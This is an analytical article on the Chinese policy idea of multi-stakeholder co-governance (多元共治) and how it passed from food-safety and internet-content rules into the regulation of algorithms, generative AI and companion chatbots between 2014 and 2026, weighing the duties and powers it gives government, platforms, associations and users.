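# Multi-stakeholder co-governance (多元共治) in Chinese AI governance

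## What co-governance means and where it came from, to 2018

Co-governance (多元共治, *duoyuan gongzhi*) is a Chinese policy term for governing a field jointly through several kinds of party, usually government, firms, industry associations and the public. Chinese officials and scholars have applied it to food safety, pollution, internet content and, since 2021, algorithms and artificial intelligence. Its fullest standard wording is in the *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued with eight other Party and government bodies. The CAC is the regulator that coordinates internet content policy and leads on most Chinese AI rules. The Opinions call for co-governance in which government supervises (政府监管), firms fulfil their duties (企业履责), industry disciplines itself (行业自律) and society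 supervises (社会监督).

Two Chinese words are both translated as "supervision". Government supervision is 监管 (*jianguan*), the regulator's power to inspect, issue orders and punish. Social supervision is 监督 (*jiandu*), which here means watching and complaining. Users file reports, the government accepts them, and firms give feedback on the outcome.

In 多元共治, 多元 joins 多 ("many") to 元 ("unit" or "element") and means plural or diverse, while 共治 joins 共 ("together") to 治 ("to govern" or "to put in order"). The phrase doesn't specify who the parties are or who makes the final decisions. Scholars often give 治 a fuller meaning. Zhang Hui (张辉), Zeng Xiong (曾雄) and Liu Peng (刘鹏) (2023), in *中国式治理现代化视域下的人工智能治理*, take governance to mean that several parties manage common affairs, with power running upwards and sideways as well as down. Officials can use the same character without committing to any such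 arrangement. The 2021 Opinions also contain a related phrase, multi-party coordination (多元协同, *duoyuan xietong*), which emphasizes acting together.

### Taking part, carrying duties and deciding

Inconsistent English translations have made the idea harder to define. In March 2014 the Chinese government promised a 社会共治制度, literally a "system of social co-governance", for food safety, as a bilingual text of the *Report on the Work of the Government* shows. The official English version, Xinhua's *Report on the work of the government* (2014), uses "full public participation" instead. A year later the same four characters, 社会共治, appeared in the *Food Safety Law of the People's Republic of China*, and one English version translates them as "joint governance by the public". A reader of the English alone would take these for two different policies, one much bolder than the other.

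A party to co-governance can take part, carry a duty or decide. It takes part when it has a channel into the process, such as commenting on a draft, sitting on a committee or reporting a violation. It carries a duty when it must do some of the work and answer for the result, as a platform does when the authorities hold it to primary responsibility (主体责任) for policing its own service. It decides when a rule depends on its vote or consent. A party can have any one of these roles without the others. For example, an online marketplace may have to police its sellers under a rule it never saw in draft. Similarly, a citizen may file complaints without having any say in what counts as an offence.

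Li Yang (李阳) (2026), in *吸纳、联结与撬动*, draws a similar distinction for pollution policy. Li argues that asking who takes part no longer explains enough, and that one must also ask how problems are defined, how costs are distributed and how policies are chosen. By these tests, the 2021 formula mostly assigns duties. Firms must take primary responsibility for the results of their algorithms, industry bodies must build up expertise, and the agencies encourage web users to join in, but no clause gives firms, industry bodies or users a vote on the rules.

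Co-governance also differs most from multistakeholderism in who makes decisions. Multistakeholderism is the Western-led practice in which governments, business, civil society and technical experts shape rules together, in some bodies without a government veto. Its standard statement is the working definition of internet governance in the Tunis Agenda, which governments adopted in November 2005 at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society. Under that definition, governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", both develop and apply the shared principles, rules and decision-making procedures that shape the internet. However, "respective roles" has no fixed content, and the Agenda later reserves authority over public policy to states. Multilateralism, by contrast, is rule-making between states, in which other parties may give advice but do not decide. China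 and Western governments have long disputed which of the two should prevail for the internet. Co-governance concerns domestic rule, so a government can consistently support it at home and multilateralism abroad.

### Imported theory and older Chinese practice

Co-governance takes much of its vocabulary from foreign theory, though its list of parties draws more on Chinese practice. Chinese academics took up the term "governance" (治理) around 2000. *告別革命慣性，變革國家治理* (roughly, "Farewell to revolutionary inertia, transform state governance"), a 2014 essay, says Chinese scholars had been using the word for just over ten years. It also says most scholars were surprised when the Communist Party made "state governance" a theme of its reform decision of November 2013. "Governance" had appealed to them as an alternative to "rule" (统治), in which the state directs and everyone else has little room to act.

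The theory behind the term came in several versions. Wang Fang (王芳) sorts them by the number of centres of power in *论政府主导下的网络社会治理*, a 2017 article on government-led governance of the network society. At one end, government rules alone. Other models divide power between state and society. In the polycentric order described by the economist Elinor Ostrom, self-organised groups manage common resources and government is at most a senior among equals. Network governance, the newest model, spreads decisions across many connected parties. Wang finds five themes in Western work on networks: plural parties, equal empowerment, flexible communication, a focus on problems, and new mechanisms. Chinese policy took up plural parties more readily than equal empowerment.

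Xie Yujin and Li Xiaoting, in *The Generative Mechanism, Scientific System, and Practical Requirements*, trace co-governance to Chinese origins instead. They begin with the "Fengqiao Experience" of the early 1960s, endorsed by Mao Zedong, in which officials mobilised local people to settle conflicts on the spot. In June 1981 the Party adopted "comprehensive governance" (综合治理) as its policy for public security, and in March 1991 the national legislature's standing committee gave the policy legal form. The approach reached the internet under Hu Jintao, who led the Party until 2012. Hu wanted unified Party leadership, strict government management, lawful operation by firms, stronger industry self-discipline and supervision by the whole of society. Xie and Li are expounding Xi Jinping's thought, which gives them a reason to find continuity, but Hu's list still supports their account because it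 already includes every party in the 2021 formula. Hu called the arrangement "management" (管理), and the word "governance" came afterwards.

### The policy texts of 2014 to 2016

In March 2014 the State Council's *政府工作报告* (2014), the annual work report to the national legislature, committed the government to "joint governance by multiple subjects" (多元主体共同治理), where a "subject" (主体) is an actor with a part to play. In Xinhua's milder English version, the government will "involve all parties in social governance". The surrounding sentences concern running communities and delivering services, including open village accounts, emergency response, petitions, legal aid, public order and a bigger role for social organisations in public services. The passage includes more openness and democratic management for villagers, but nothing about outside parties writing national policy.

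Food safety legislation gave the idea a basis in law. The National People's Congress' *Food Safety Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), revised on 24 April 2015 and in force from 1 October, lists social co-governance in Article 3 alongside prevention, risk management and control of the whole process. The article *利益均衡* (2017), on balancing interests in food safety, lists the parties that have responsibilities under the law: producers and traders, government, food industry associations, consumer associations, other consumer organisations and individuals.

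Environmental policy followed in March 2016, when the five-year plan called for government, firms and the public to govern the environment together. Qin Tianbao (秦天宝) and Duan Weiwei (段帷帷) (2016), in *多元共治助推环境治理体系现代化*, read this as a move away from control by government alone. They also cite a 2015 State Council plan for cutting red tape, which listed social co-governance among its principles, alongside lawful supervision and the matching of powers with responsibilities. The link to cutting red tape helps explain why co-governance appealed to administrators, because if officials approve less in advance, somebody else has to do more of the checking afterwards. Even Qin, a lawyer sympathetic to co-governance, describes the goal in *法治视野下环境多元共治的功能定位* (2019) as a system that government leads and in which several parties take part, which stops short of shared authority.

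### Should the state stay at the centre?

Wang, who directs a research centre on the network society at Nankai University, accepts that many parties should take part in governing but rejects equality among them. Some Western theorists want citizens, firms and non-profit groups to share the work of governing on an equal footing, and a few would at times do without government authority. Wang replies that, in the experience of various countries, equal participation by many parties "does not really exist". The article cites the political scientists Stephen Bell and Andrew Hindmoor, who found very few cases in which non-state parties pursued common policy goals with government at the margin. Wang adds that too much stress on equality slows public decisions and weakens their execution. Wang also argues that government belongs at the centre of the network because the parties' interests fundamentally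 differ and government bears more responsibility than any other party for national security, social stability, economic development and culture.

Wang wants officials to contract out services and policy research, choose and supervise the contractors, and hear complaints, while the public monitors the officials. One of Wang's cases is the search company Baidu. In 2016, public anger online over the death of a student, Wei Zexi, and pressure from regulators together led it to stop selling top places in its medical search results. Wang's evidence on consultation is much weaker. A Beijing city website received 504 suggestions in the two years to January 2017 and recorded 140 responses, which is very few for a city of over twenty million people.

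Wang also moves too quickly from saying that joint decision-making is rare to saying that it is undesirable. One of Wang's own examples is the water forum in Sacramento, California, where environmental groups, businesses, farmers and local governments decided together how to manage a limited water supply. The talks took five years, though, which supports Wang's point about speed.

Other Chinese writers saw the same inequality as the main defect. The 2014 essay on state governance went furthest, arguing that once a country has settled its basic political institutions, the state should govern by law, the market should allocate resources by price, and society should govern itself through citizens' autonomy and self-discipline. That would give social organisations a sphere of their own, whereas in Wang's model they help government from its periphery. The essay also expressed political hopes for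 this arrangement. One of its headings refers to using "lower-level democracy" to force "higher-level democracy".

Writers on food and drugs made a more practical case. In *药品安全* (2015), Tang Minhao (唐民皓), a former deputy head of Shanghai's food and drug regulator, found that firms, trade associations and third-party bodies had not taken a full part in drug regulation, and wanted a stronger role for firms and associations. *利益均衡* was more critical, calling co-governance in practice a state-centred form of management, loose and inefficient, with more form than content. It attributed nearly 70 per cent of food safety incidents to people in the supply chain who acted knowingly and for gain. It proposed giving social groups a full chance to press their own interests and to bargain over how benefits and burdens are divided.

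Early experience with the 2015 law gives the critics some support. After more than a year of the law, Luo Ying (罗英) found in *论我国食品安全自我规制的规范构造与功能优化* that firms had too little motive to regulate themselves and that collective self-regulation lagged. Regulators received 577,915 food complaints in 2016, 41 per cent more than the year before, while the number of food cases they dealt with fell by 29 per cent to 171,221. These figures cannot show whether the law failed, because complaints could have risen either because food got worse or because people became more willing to report it. Luo's finding about motive matters more for the dispute. Wang argues that whoever is responsible for the outcome should have the central role, but the law also made firms responsible for a good part of the outcome, and they had little say in the terms.

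### The Party's list of 2017 and 2018

The Party leadership favoured a strong centre. In October 2017 Xi Jinping's report to the 19th Party Congress called for social governance through "co-building, co-governing and sharing" (共建共治共享). The official English again translated 共治 as "participation". Under the same passage, Party committees lead, government takes responsibility, society assists and the public takes part, with law as the safeguard. Scholars still use the slogan and interpret it broadly. In *算法偏误的公共治理*, Gu Xin (顾昕) and Guo Fenglin (郭凤林) (2025) use it as the basis for a proposal on biased algorithms, in which government would rely less on administrative orders and more on arranging how market, community and state work together.

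Xi applied the approach to the internet in April 2018, at a national conference on cybersecurity and informatisation. Xie and Li quote his description of "multi-subject participation" (多主体参与), in which Party committees lead, the government manages, firms fulfil their duties, society supervises and web users discipline themselves.

| Party | Hu Jintao's list | Xi Jinping, April 2018 | CAC and others, September 2021 |
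|---|---|---|---|
| Party committees | unified leadership | lead | not listed |
| Government | manages strictly | manages | supervises |
| Firms | operate lawfully | fulfil their duties | fulfil their duties |
| Industry | strengthens self-discipline | not listed | disciplines itself |
| Society | supervises jointly | supervises | supervises |
| Web users | not listed | discipline themselves | not listed |

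Self-discipline moved from industry to individual users in 2018 and back to industry in 2021. The Party's absence from the last column means little, since its Central Propaganda Department was one of the nine bodies that issued the Opinions. A reorganisation in March 2018 shows who decides more clearly than any of the lists. It turned the Party's leading group for the internet into the Central Cybersecurity and Informatization Commission, whose work, in Xi's words, includes "making the final call" on important and difficult questions. The other participants' tasks became part of what the Party calls the comprehensive network governance system (网络综合治理体系), its overall scheme for running the internet. In 2019 the CAC wrote many of these tasks into binding rules on online content.

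## The 2019 internet content rules and the part given to each party

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published the *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* on 20 December 2019, and they took effect on 1 March 2020. Other translators call them the Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem. "Ecology" here means the general state of online content. The term co-governance (多元共治) never appears in the Chinese text, but Article 2 comes close. It defines the governance of online content as work by "governments, enterprises, society, netizens and other subjects", who together promote "positive energy" (正能量), meaning uplifting content that suits the Party's aims, and deal with illegal and harmful material. The stated goal is the comprehensive network governance system.

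Some commentators quickly saw the rules' likeness to co-governance. The CAC opened a draft to public comment on 10 September 2019, according to Xinhua's *Internet watchdog solicits public opinion on draft internet management regulation* (2019). That month the news app of *China Youth Daily*, the Communist Youth League's newspaper, published a commentary on the draft, which China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, later translated. The commentary praised the "diversification" of the parties that govern and called the result 协同共治, "collaborative governance", which shares its last two characters with the Chinese term for co-governance. A CAC official interviewed in December instead discussed how the rules clarify which information counts as positive, illegal or harmful.

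In 2017, another CAC official had already come closer to the later formula when introducing the regulator's rules on group chats. The official said that governing group chats required government departments, internet firms and the public, and listed complaints, public appraisal and industry self-discipline among the means. The CAC was therefore using the idea well before it put the phrase into its 2021 policy on algorithms.

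The Provisions sort content into three categories. Article 5 lists seven kinds that the state encourages, beginning with Xi Jinping Thought. Article 6 bans eleven kinds, from subversion and leaked state secrets to gambling, pornography and slander. Article 7 lists nine kinds of "adverse" information that everyone must resist, including misleading headlines, celebrity scandal, "improperly commenting on" disasters, and anything else that harms the online ecology.

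*ネットワーク情報コンテンツ環境ガバナンス規定* (2021), by Yamamoto Kenji (山本賢二) and Wu Jinchao (呉金超), is a Japanese translation of the rules with commentary. Wu, who wrote the article-by-article part, found the last item of Article 7 vague because people will disagree about what counts as a bad effect. Wu also thought it distinctive that the rules bind individuals in the same way as organisations. Article 41 defines anyone who makes, copies or publishes content as a "producer", so a person who reposts something has to follow the same lists as a newspaper.

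### Duties, powers and penalties

| Party | Duty | Power | Penalty for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC and its local offices | Coordinate the work (Article 3); enforce jointly with other agencies (30); inspect platforms (31); keep a register of violations (32); set up a joint evaluation (33) | Summon and warn platforms, order corrections, suspend updates (36, 37); with other agencies, bar serious offenders from the industry (39) | None stated |
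| Platforms | Take primary responsibility for content (8); run review and inspection systems (9); stop, record and report listed content (10); publish rules (15); handle complaints (16); write a yearly report (17) | Warn users, restrict functions, suspend updates, close accounts (34); grade users' accounts (15) | For breaches of Article 10, punishment under other laws (35); for most other duties, a summons and warning, then suspension of updates (36, 37) |
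| Users | Post nothing illegal and resist adverse content (18); manage any group they run (19) | Complain and report (20) | Punishment under other laws (38); in serious cases, limits on what they may do online (39) |
| Industry associations | None that binds (26 to 29) | Write codes and review standards (27); reward and discipline members (29) | None stated |

The rules give platforms most of the duties, including policing their users. Article 15 requires each platform to keep credit ratings for user accounts and to adjust its services to the rating. The penalty clauses apply to the specific tasks listed after Article 8 but, oddly, not to Article 8 itself, which contains the general duty of primary responsibility. Officials can therefore punish a platform for lacking a complaints button or an annual report.

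The penalties depend on the violation. If a platform neglects its internal systems, the CAC's municipal office or a higher one summons its managers, warns them and sets a deadline. It suspends updates only if the platform refuses to comply or the case is serious. If a platform spreads banned content, Article 35 leaves the penalty to the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and other legislation. The September draft had included fines of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan for serious content violations, but China Media Project found that the final version dropped them. The size of any fine now depends on other laws, which can change without an amendment to the Provisions.

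Recent enforcement relied more on talks than on fines. China Daily reports that in 2025 the authorities summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for talks, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521. They also shut down 9,637 websites and apps. These totals cover all internet law enforcement, so they don't show how many cases came under the Provisions.

### "Shall" and "encourage"

The 2019 rules use 应当 (*yingdang*, "shall") for duties and 鼓励 (*guli*, "encourage") for actions that are wanted but not required. Most of the articles on platforms use 应当, while all four articles on industry associations (Articles 26 to 29) use 鼓励. An association that never writes a code therefore breaks no rule, and Article 38, which lists the duties punishable under other laws, omits these four articles. An association that does write a code gains little, because platforms do not have to adopt it and the CAC does not have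 to consult the association.

Summaries can easily blur the distinction between what the rules require and what they encourage. *Provisions on the Governance of Network Information Content Ecology Goes Into Effect*, a client note from the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, lists products suitable for minors among the things platforms must provide, but Article 13 only encourages platforms to provide them.

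Article 20 encourages users to report bad content, and nobody can punish a user who doesn't. But once a user complains, Article 16 requires the platform to accept the report promptly, deal with it and tell the user the result. This gives users some influence over individual cases.

A user whose post the platform removes has much less recourse. The Provisions contain no appeal procedure. Article 22 forbids everyone, including platforms, to delete information in a way that violates another person's lawful rights, and Article 38 allows punishment for doing so. But a platform must remove listed content immediately and faces direct punishment for leaving it up, so it will probably delete a post when in doubt.

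The Chinese text of Articles 30 to 33, which cover the CAC, uses neither word. It simply states that the agencies set up joint enforcement, inspect platforms and so on, and the English translation adds "shall". No article provides a remedy if the agencies fail to do these things.

### The joint evaluation in Article 33

Article 33 comes closest to creating a shared institution. Under it, the CAC's offices at every level set up a "supervision and evaluation mechanism" in which government, firms, society and internet users all take part, and regularly evaluate how well the platforms in their area govern content.

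This gives non-state parties a role, but the article leaves out nearly everything that would make the role meaningful. It has no rule on who chooses the participants, whether they vote, whether anyone publishes the results, or whether a poor mark has consequences for a platform. A local office could meet the requirement with a panel of independent users and published scores, or with only a questionnaire. Participants also have a mandate to assess only the platforms, not the CAC or the three lists of content.

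Platforms' annual reports could give the panel evidence, since Article 17 requires them to cover the platform's work, the performance of the manager in charge and "social evaluation". But the article doesn't specify who receives the reports or require their publication. Yamamoto and Wu conclude from Articles 17 and 33 that the reports go to the CAC's offices. If so, the public would evaluate platforms without necessarily seeing the main record of what they did.

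Outsiders had one earlier chance to influence the rules, the public consultation on the draft. China Media Project compared the draft with the final text and found little substantive change apart from the fines. The comparison gives no sign that the comments shaped the rules, but it does not prove that the CAC ignored them, since they may have been few or favourable.

### Recommendation algorithms and deep learning

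Article 12 is one of two articles that brought AI into this arrangement. It covers platforms that use personalised recommendation, the software that chooses what each user sees next. These platforms must build a recommendation model that meets the requirements of Articles 10 and 11, and must provide for human intervention and users' own choices. Foreign observers noticed this straight away, as the title of the Benton Institute's *China’s New Internet-Censorship Rules Highlight Role of Algorithms* (2019) shows.

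The reference to Article 11 may in practice turn an encouragement into an order. The first part of that article encourages platforms to display the Party-approved content of Article 5 in prominent places, such as home pages, trending lists and default searches. The second part forbids them to show the adverse content of Article 7 there. A platform whose editors choose the home page by hand may ignore the first part without penalty. But a platform that uses a recommendation model "shall" make the model fit Article 11, and it faces punishment under Article 37 if the model doesn't. One can argue that an encouragement is not a "requirement" and so never becomes binding, but a cautious company would probably not want to test that argument with its regulator.

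Article 23 bars users, producers and platforms from using "deep learning or virtual reality" for activities that laws or administrative regulations already prohibit. Deep learning is the family of AI methods that makes convincing fake video possible. The article confirms that existing prohibitions apply to the use of these technologies, and creates no new offence.

The CAC and the ministries for culture and broadcasting had issued separate rules on online audio and video services a month earlier, on 18 November 2019. In a question-and-answer text on those rules, a CAC official said deepfakes (深度伪造) concentrate and magnify existing risks. The official put threats to national security and social stability first, and harm to other people's rights last.

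### A deepfake in a group chat

Suppose a man uses a face-swapping tool to fake a video of a neighbour stealing parcels, and posts it in a residents' group chat. He counts as a producer because he made and published the video, and as a user because he posted it through a chat service. Article 6 lists slander as illegal content, Article 21 forbids slander online, and Article 23 forbids using deep learning to commit it.

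The resident who runs the group has to act first. Article 19 requires anyone who sets up or manages a chat group to regulate what members publish there, following the law, the user agreement and the platform's rules. The manager would naturally delete the video and warn the man, though the article doesn't prescribe specific steps. If the manager does nothing, Article 38 allows the authorities to punish the manager too, under other applicable laws. When the CAC published its group-chat rules in 2017, it complained that negligent managers were letting rumours, fraud and pornography spread.

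The neighbour hears about the video and complains through the platform's reporting page. The platform must deal with the complaint promptly and tell her the result. Even without a complaint, Article 10 requires the platform to act immediately when it discovers the video, keep a record and report the matter to the authorities. Article 34 gives it a range of measures against the man, from a warning and restricted functions to closing his account. So the company's moderators decide whether the video is slander before any official or judge has looked at it.

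The man may then owe the neighbour damages under Article 40. If the slander is a crime, he faces prosecution, and if it isn't, the authorities can still impose an administrative penalty. If the platform had found the video and left it up, the authorities would deal with it under the Cybersecurity Law, as Article 35 provides. If it had only failed to answer the neighbour, they would summon and warn it under Article 37. Industry associations have no direct part in the case, though the moderators might be using a review standard that one wrote.

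If the neighbour had agreed to appear in a comic face-swap video, Article 23 would not apply, because nothing about the video would be unlawful. The platform could still remove it under the catch-all in Article 7 if it judged that the video harmed the online ecology.

### How much of the work each party does

Yan, Song and Wang (2024), researchers at Wuhan University, tried to map this division of labour in *Ecological Collaborative Governance of Network Information Content Based on Institutional Text Analysis*. They collected 77 documents from government, industry organisations and platforms, and coded them using grounded theory, in which researchers label passages first and then build categories from the labels. They merged the resulting 160 initial concepts into 31 categories, then 10 sub-categories and finally 3 main ones: what the parties govern, who governs, and what they do.

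Yan and colleagues identify four governing parties (government, industry organisations, platforms and users) that cooperate to prevent bad content, deal with it when it appears and handle the consequences. They also report shortcomings in the cooperation and propose improvements. The study is good evidence that government rules, association codes and platform policies divide the roles in the same way. It is weaker evidence of what the parties actually do, because the documents set out what their writers wanted to happen. None of the documents come from users, so the users' role in the study is the one that officials, associations and companies gave them.

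Figures on public reports reflect actual behaviour more closely. The CAC's reporting centre publishes monthly totals of reports of illegal and harmful content. *2025年11月全国受理网络违法和不良信息举报1974.1万件* (Zhang Gang 张岗, 2025) covers November 2025, *今年8月全国受理网络举报1797.2万件* (Wang Sibei 王思北, 2026) covers August 2026, and *今年10月全国受理网络举报同比下降9.4%* (Wang Sibei, 2026) covers October.

| Reports accepted (millions) | November 2025 | August 2026 | October 2026 |
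|---|---|---|---|
| CAC reporting centre | 0.499 | 0.744 | 0.762 |
| Local CAC offices | 0.708 | 0.560 | 0.549 |
| Platforms | 18.534 | 16.668 | 16.308 |
| Total | 19.741 | 17.972 | 17.619 |

In October 2026 the public made about 570,000 reports a day, and about 93 per cent of them went to platforms. To take them all, the CAC's own centre would have had to handle about 23 times its caseload. Companies therefore bear primary responsibility in practice, since they receive nearly all the complaints.

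The October total was 9.4 per cent lower than a year earlier. The drop could be due to less bad content, better automatic filtering or less interest in reporting, and the figures don't show which. They also count reports that platforms and offices accepted, without showing how many were justified. A July 2026 *People's Daily* article on public reporting opened with a caller in Wenzhou who reported an illegal gambling link. The site soon closed, but no published rate shows how typical that result was.

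### Participation or censorship

China Media Project sees all this as a way to enlist more people in the Party's control of information. It connects the Provisions with the Fengqiao Experience and with Xi Jinping's revival of the "mass line", the Mao-era practice of mobilising ordinary people behind Party policy. Its best evidence is Article 5, which sets out the content of positive propaganda in seven points and addresses them to everyone who publishes online. Under earlier leaders, positive propaganda was a duty of the news media, and officials seldom spelled out what it should contain. The day after the Provisions were published, Japan's Kyodo news agency, quoted by Yamamoto and Wu, reported that tighter control of speech was inevitable and that a wide range of content could become punishable, depending on how the Party and government interpreted the rules.

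Defenders start from the scale of the problem. In China Daily (2023), experts discussing cyberbullying and false information said that joint action by authorities and platforms would protect people better, but that the internet would become orderly only when every user behaved. The reporting figures support the practical part of this argument, since no office could read half a million complaints a day, let alone the posts behind them. The person in a faked video is also likely to learn of it before any inspector does. Much of what people report, such as gambling sites and pornography, would also break the law or platform rules in many countries that critics do not accuse of running a mass line.

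Yamamoto compares China with Japan, where some people also want curbs on the abuse of online freedom. Japan leaves individuals to judge which information is good or bad, while in China the Party and government judge. The defenders explain why the work of checking has to be shared, but not why the state alone should write the lists, which is what the critics object to. A regulator could need millions of helpers to find fraudulent links and still have no good reason to decide what counts as an improper comment on a flood.

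The critics wrote before the rules had been applied. The word "mass" overstates what users must do, because reporting is voluntary and the sanctions for weak policing fall mainly on platforms and, in principle, on people who run groups. Wu is more patient and argues that every state limits freedom in some way and that observers should watch how officials apply the Provisions.

Official statistics would be more useful here if they gave separate numbers for each type of report. The monthly notices list pornography, gambling, infringement of rights and rumours, but give only a combined total. The two sides differ most on rumours, because people can report both an invented story about a neighbour and an accurate but unwelcome account of an accident under that label.

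## How the formula passed into algorithm and AI policy, 2021 to 2026

Eighteen months after the content rules took effect, Chinese regulators turned to the algorithms that decide who sees what. The *Guiding Opinions* of 17 September 2021 allowed about three years to build a system for governing algorithms, and point II(2) called for 算法安全多元共治, the co-governance of algorithm security. "Security" (安全) is meant broadly here, since the CAC and its partner agencies wanted specialist teams to look for technical flaws and for risks to ideology, social fairness and ethics, in that order.

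Point II(2) includes a commitment to clarify the "rights, obligations and responsibilities" of government, firms, industry organisations and internet users. The next four points describe what each of them does but set out no rights. Under II(3), the CAC and eight kinds of department, from propaganda to broadcasting, act together through a long-term arrangement with no outside members. Under II(4), firms are to set up systems for algorithm security and for ethics review, though the English translation by Katharin Tai and Rogier Creemers omits the ethics review. Under II(5), industry organisations are to explain algorithms to the public and pool resources. II(6) covers social supervision.

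### From policy to binding rules

The Opinions are policy guidance and carry no penalties. Binding rules followed on 31 December 2021, when the CAC and three other national agencies issued provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force from 1 March 2022. In DigiChina's English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), the term co-governance does not appear, but every party in the Opinions keeps a role. The CAC coordinates, and the agencies for telecommunications, public security and market regulation supervise within their own fields. Article 5 encourages industry organisations to write standards. Article 7 gives service providers primary responsibility, Article 22 requires them to open complaint channels, and Article 30 lets anyone report a violation to the authorities.

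The drafters probably consulted the Opinions. The draft provisions were open for comment when the Opinions came out, and the final text added ethics review, which was in the Opinions but not in the draft. The drafters adopted this duty without the slogan, which makes sense because a regulation has to specify what a particular party must do and gains little from a general description of the arrangement.

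The CAC and six other departments then issued interim measures on generative AI on 10 July 2023 (Liu Xiaoxiao (刘肖肖) and Yang Guoliang (杨国梁), 2026, *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*). The measures focus on one party, the provider that offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China.

Rules on human-like AI, such as companion chatbots, added roles for app stores and guardians. The CAC and four other departments released them on 10 April 2026, as Jiang Chenglong (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, and they took effect on 15 July. In the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the rules again include agencies, industry organisations, providers and users who complain, but do not mention co-governance. App stores must check whether a companion app has completed its safety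 assessment and filing, and must refuse or remove apps that break the rules. Parents and other guardians can receive risk alerts, see an overview of a child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

Other rules appeared within weeks. Duan Zhichao (段志超), Wang Yuting (王雨婷) and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, list ten departments' measures on AI ethics review, standards for humanoid robots, and a CAC draft on digital virtual humans. They see ethics review as the base layer of the framework. It had grown from a few words in the Opinions in 2021 to a procedure with its own regulation by April 2026.

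### Two phrases in the "AI Plus" Opinions

The State Council, China's cabinet, used the term co-governance in its August 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy and government, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. In the Chinese text, 多元共治 occurs only once, in the heading of an item on public security. The plan aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

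Although that heading refers to co-governance, the paragraph under it describes how officials could govern with AI. It calls for a public security system covering "natural persons, digital humans, intelligent robots". These are the paragraph's plural elements (多元), and they are mainly things for the state to govern. The rest concerns the state's use of AI in safety inspections, disaster relief, early warning, policing, national security and control of online information. The paragraph does not mention firms or industry associations, and it refers to the public only in the phrase "mobilization of society".

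Point 14, which covers the governance of AI itself, uses multi-party coordination (多元协同) instead. It calls for stronger government guidance and industry self-discipline, within a pattern of governance that is "dynamic, agile, diverse, and collaborative". It omits two of the four parts of the 2021 formula, social supervision and the duties of firms. The government's role is also to "guide" (引导), where in 2021 it was to "supervise" (监管).

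The softer wording suits a document whose main purpose is to promote AI, but it did not release firms from their duties. The binding rules remained in force, and in the same point the State Council calls for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Anyone who cites the Opinions as a commitment to co-governance of AI is relying on the wrong paragraph, the one on public security. The English translation makes this mistake easy because it renders that paragraph's heading as "diversified and collaborative", almost the same words as in point 14.

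An official newspaper merged the two passages within weeks. Under a subheading about "Multi-Party Coordination", Science and Technology Daily's *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern* (2025) presents co-governance as the State Council's answer to the risks of AI, including opaque models, false output and deepfakes. One of its proposals joins the public security system for people, robots and digital humans to a "dynamic and agile governance pattern", a phrase from point 14. The commentary then lists four areas of work for a collaborative system, which are law, public safety, cyberspace and emergency response, but doesn't define any party's role in them. The commentary is good evidence that officials and state media treat the two phrases as interchangeable, though it doesn't reliably show what the State Council decided.

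### What changed after public comment

Public consultation gives firms and citizens their clearest chance to influence a rule. The CAC published its draft on recommendation algorithms on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September. Readers can compare the draft with the final rule using DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021).

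For users, the most important change was to the rule on explanations. The draft gave users who believed that an algorithm had greatly affected their interests a right to demand an explanation and a remedy. Under the final Article 17, a provider must give an explanation and bear liability under the law when its algorithm actually has such an effect, so a user's belief is no longer enough. The article also drops the right to demand a remedy.

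The clause became stronger in another respect. The draft left violations to other laws, while the final text lets the agencies issue warnings themselves where no other law applies. They can also fine a provider if it refuses to correct the problem or if the case is serious. The drafters may have thought a separate user right unnecessary because the Personal Information Protection Law, in force from November 2021, already let people demand explanations of automated decisions with a major effect on them.

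Other changes weakened some protections and strengthened others. The CAC dropped users' option to revise labels and a ban on discriminatory user labels. It also changed "shall" to "encourage" in the article on making search and ranking rules easier to understand. It added protection for older people and the general right to report violations, and it raised the maximum fine from 30,000 to 100,000 yuan.

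The rules on human-like AI changed even more between the CAC's draft of 27 December 2025 and the final version.

| Matter | Draft, December 2025 | Final, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally | Continuous emotional interaction only; customer service, work assistants, teaching and research tools are exempt if they don't involve it |
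| Industry organisations | The state encourages self-discipline | They strengthen self-discipline, without "encourage" |
| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual relatives or partners; under 14, a guardian's consent for other human-like services |
| Older users | No simulation of their relatives | No such ban; guidance and risk warnings |
| User who threatens suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The provider steps in with help or other necessary measures |
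| Training AI on users' chats | Only with separate consent | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None in the measures | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 where people's life or health suffers |

The rules became narrower in scope, gave companies more freedom to train on conversations and eased their duty in emergencies. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a note for clients, also highlights the exemption for services without ongoing emotional interaction. But companies lost the teenage market for virtual partners and became liable to fines. The change for industry organisations has little practical effect, because the penalty article covers only providers.

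These changes are much larger than those China Media Project found in the 2019 content rules. They could mean that the CAC now listens more to outsiders, or they could equally come from bargaining within the government. In both cases, the CAC issued the draft alone but issued the final text jointly with other agencies, three in 2021 and four in 2026. DigiChina suggests that a new article in the 2021 text against monopolistic uses of algorithms reflected the market regulator's involvement.

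Published comments would help to separate the two explanations. In its December 2025 notice, the CAC gave an email address, a postal address and a deadline of 25 January 2026, but did not promise to publish the comments or explain which ones it accepted. A company that asked for the exemption for work assistants could see that the rules included it, but could not tell from them whether its comment had made any difference.

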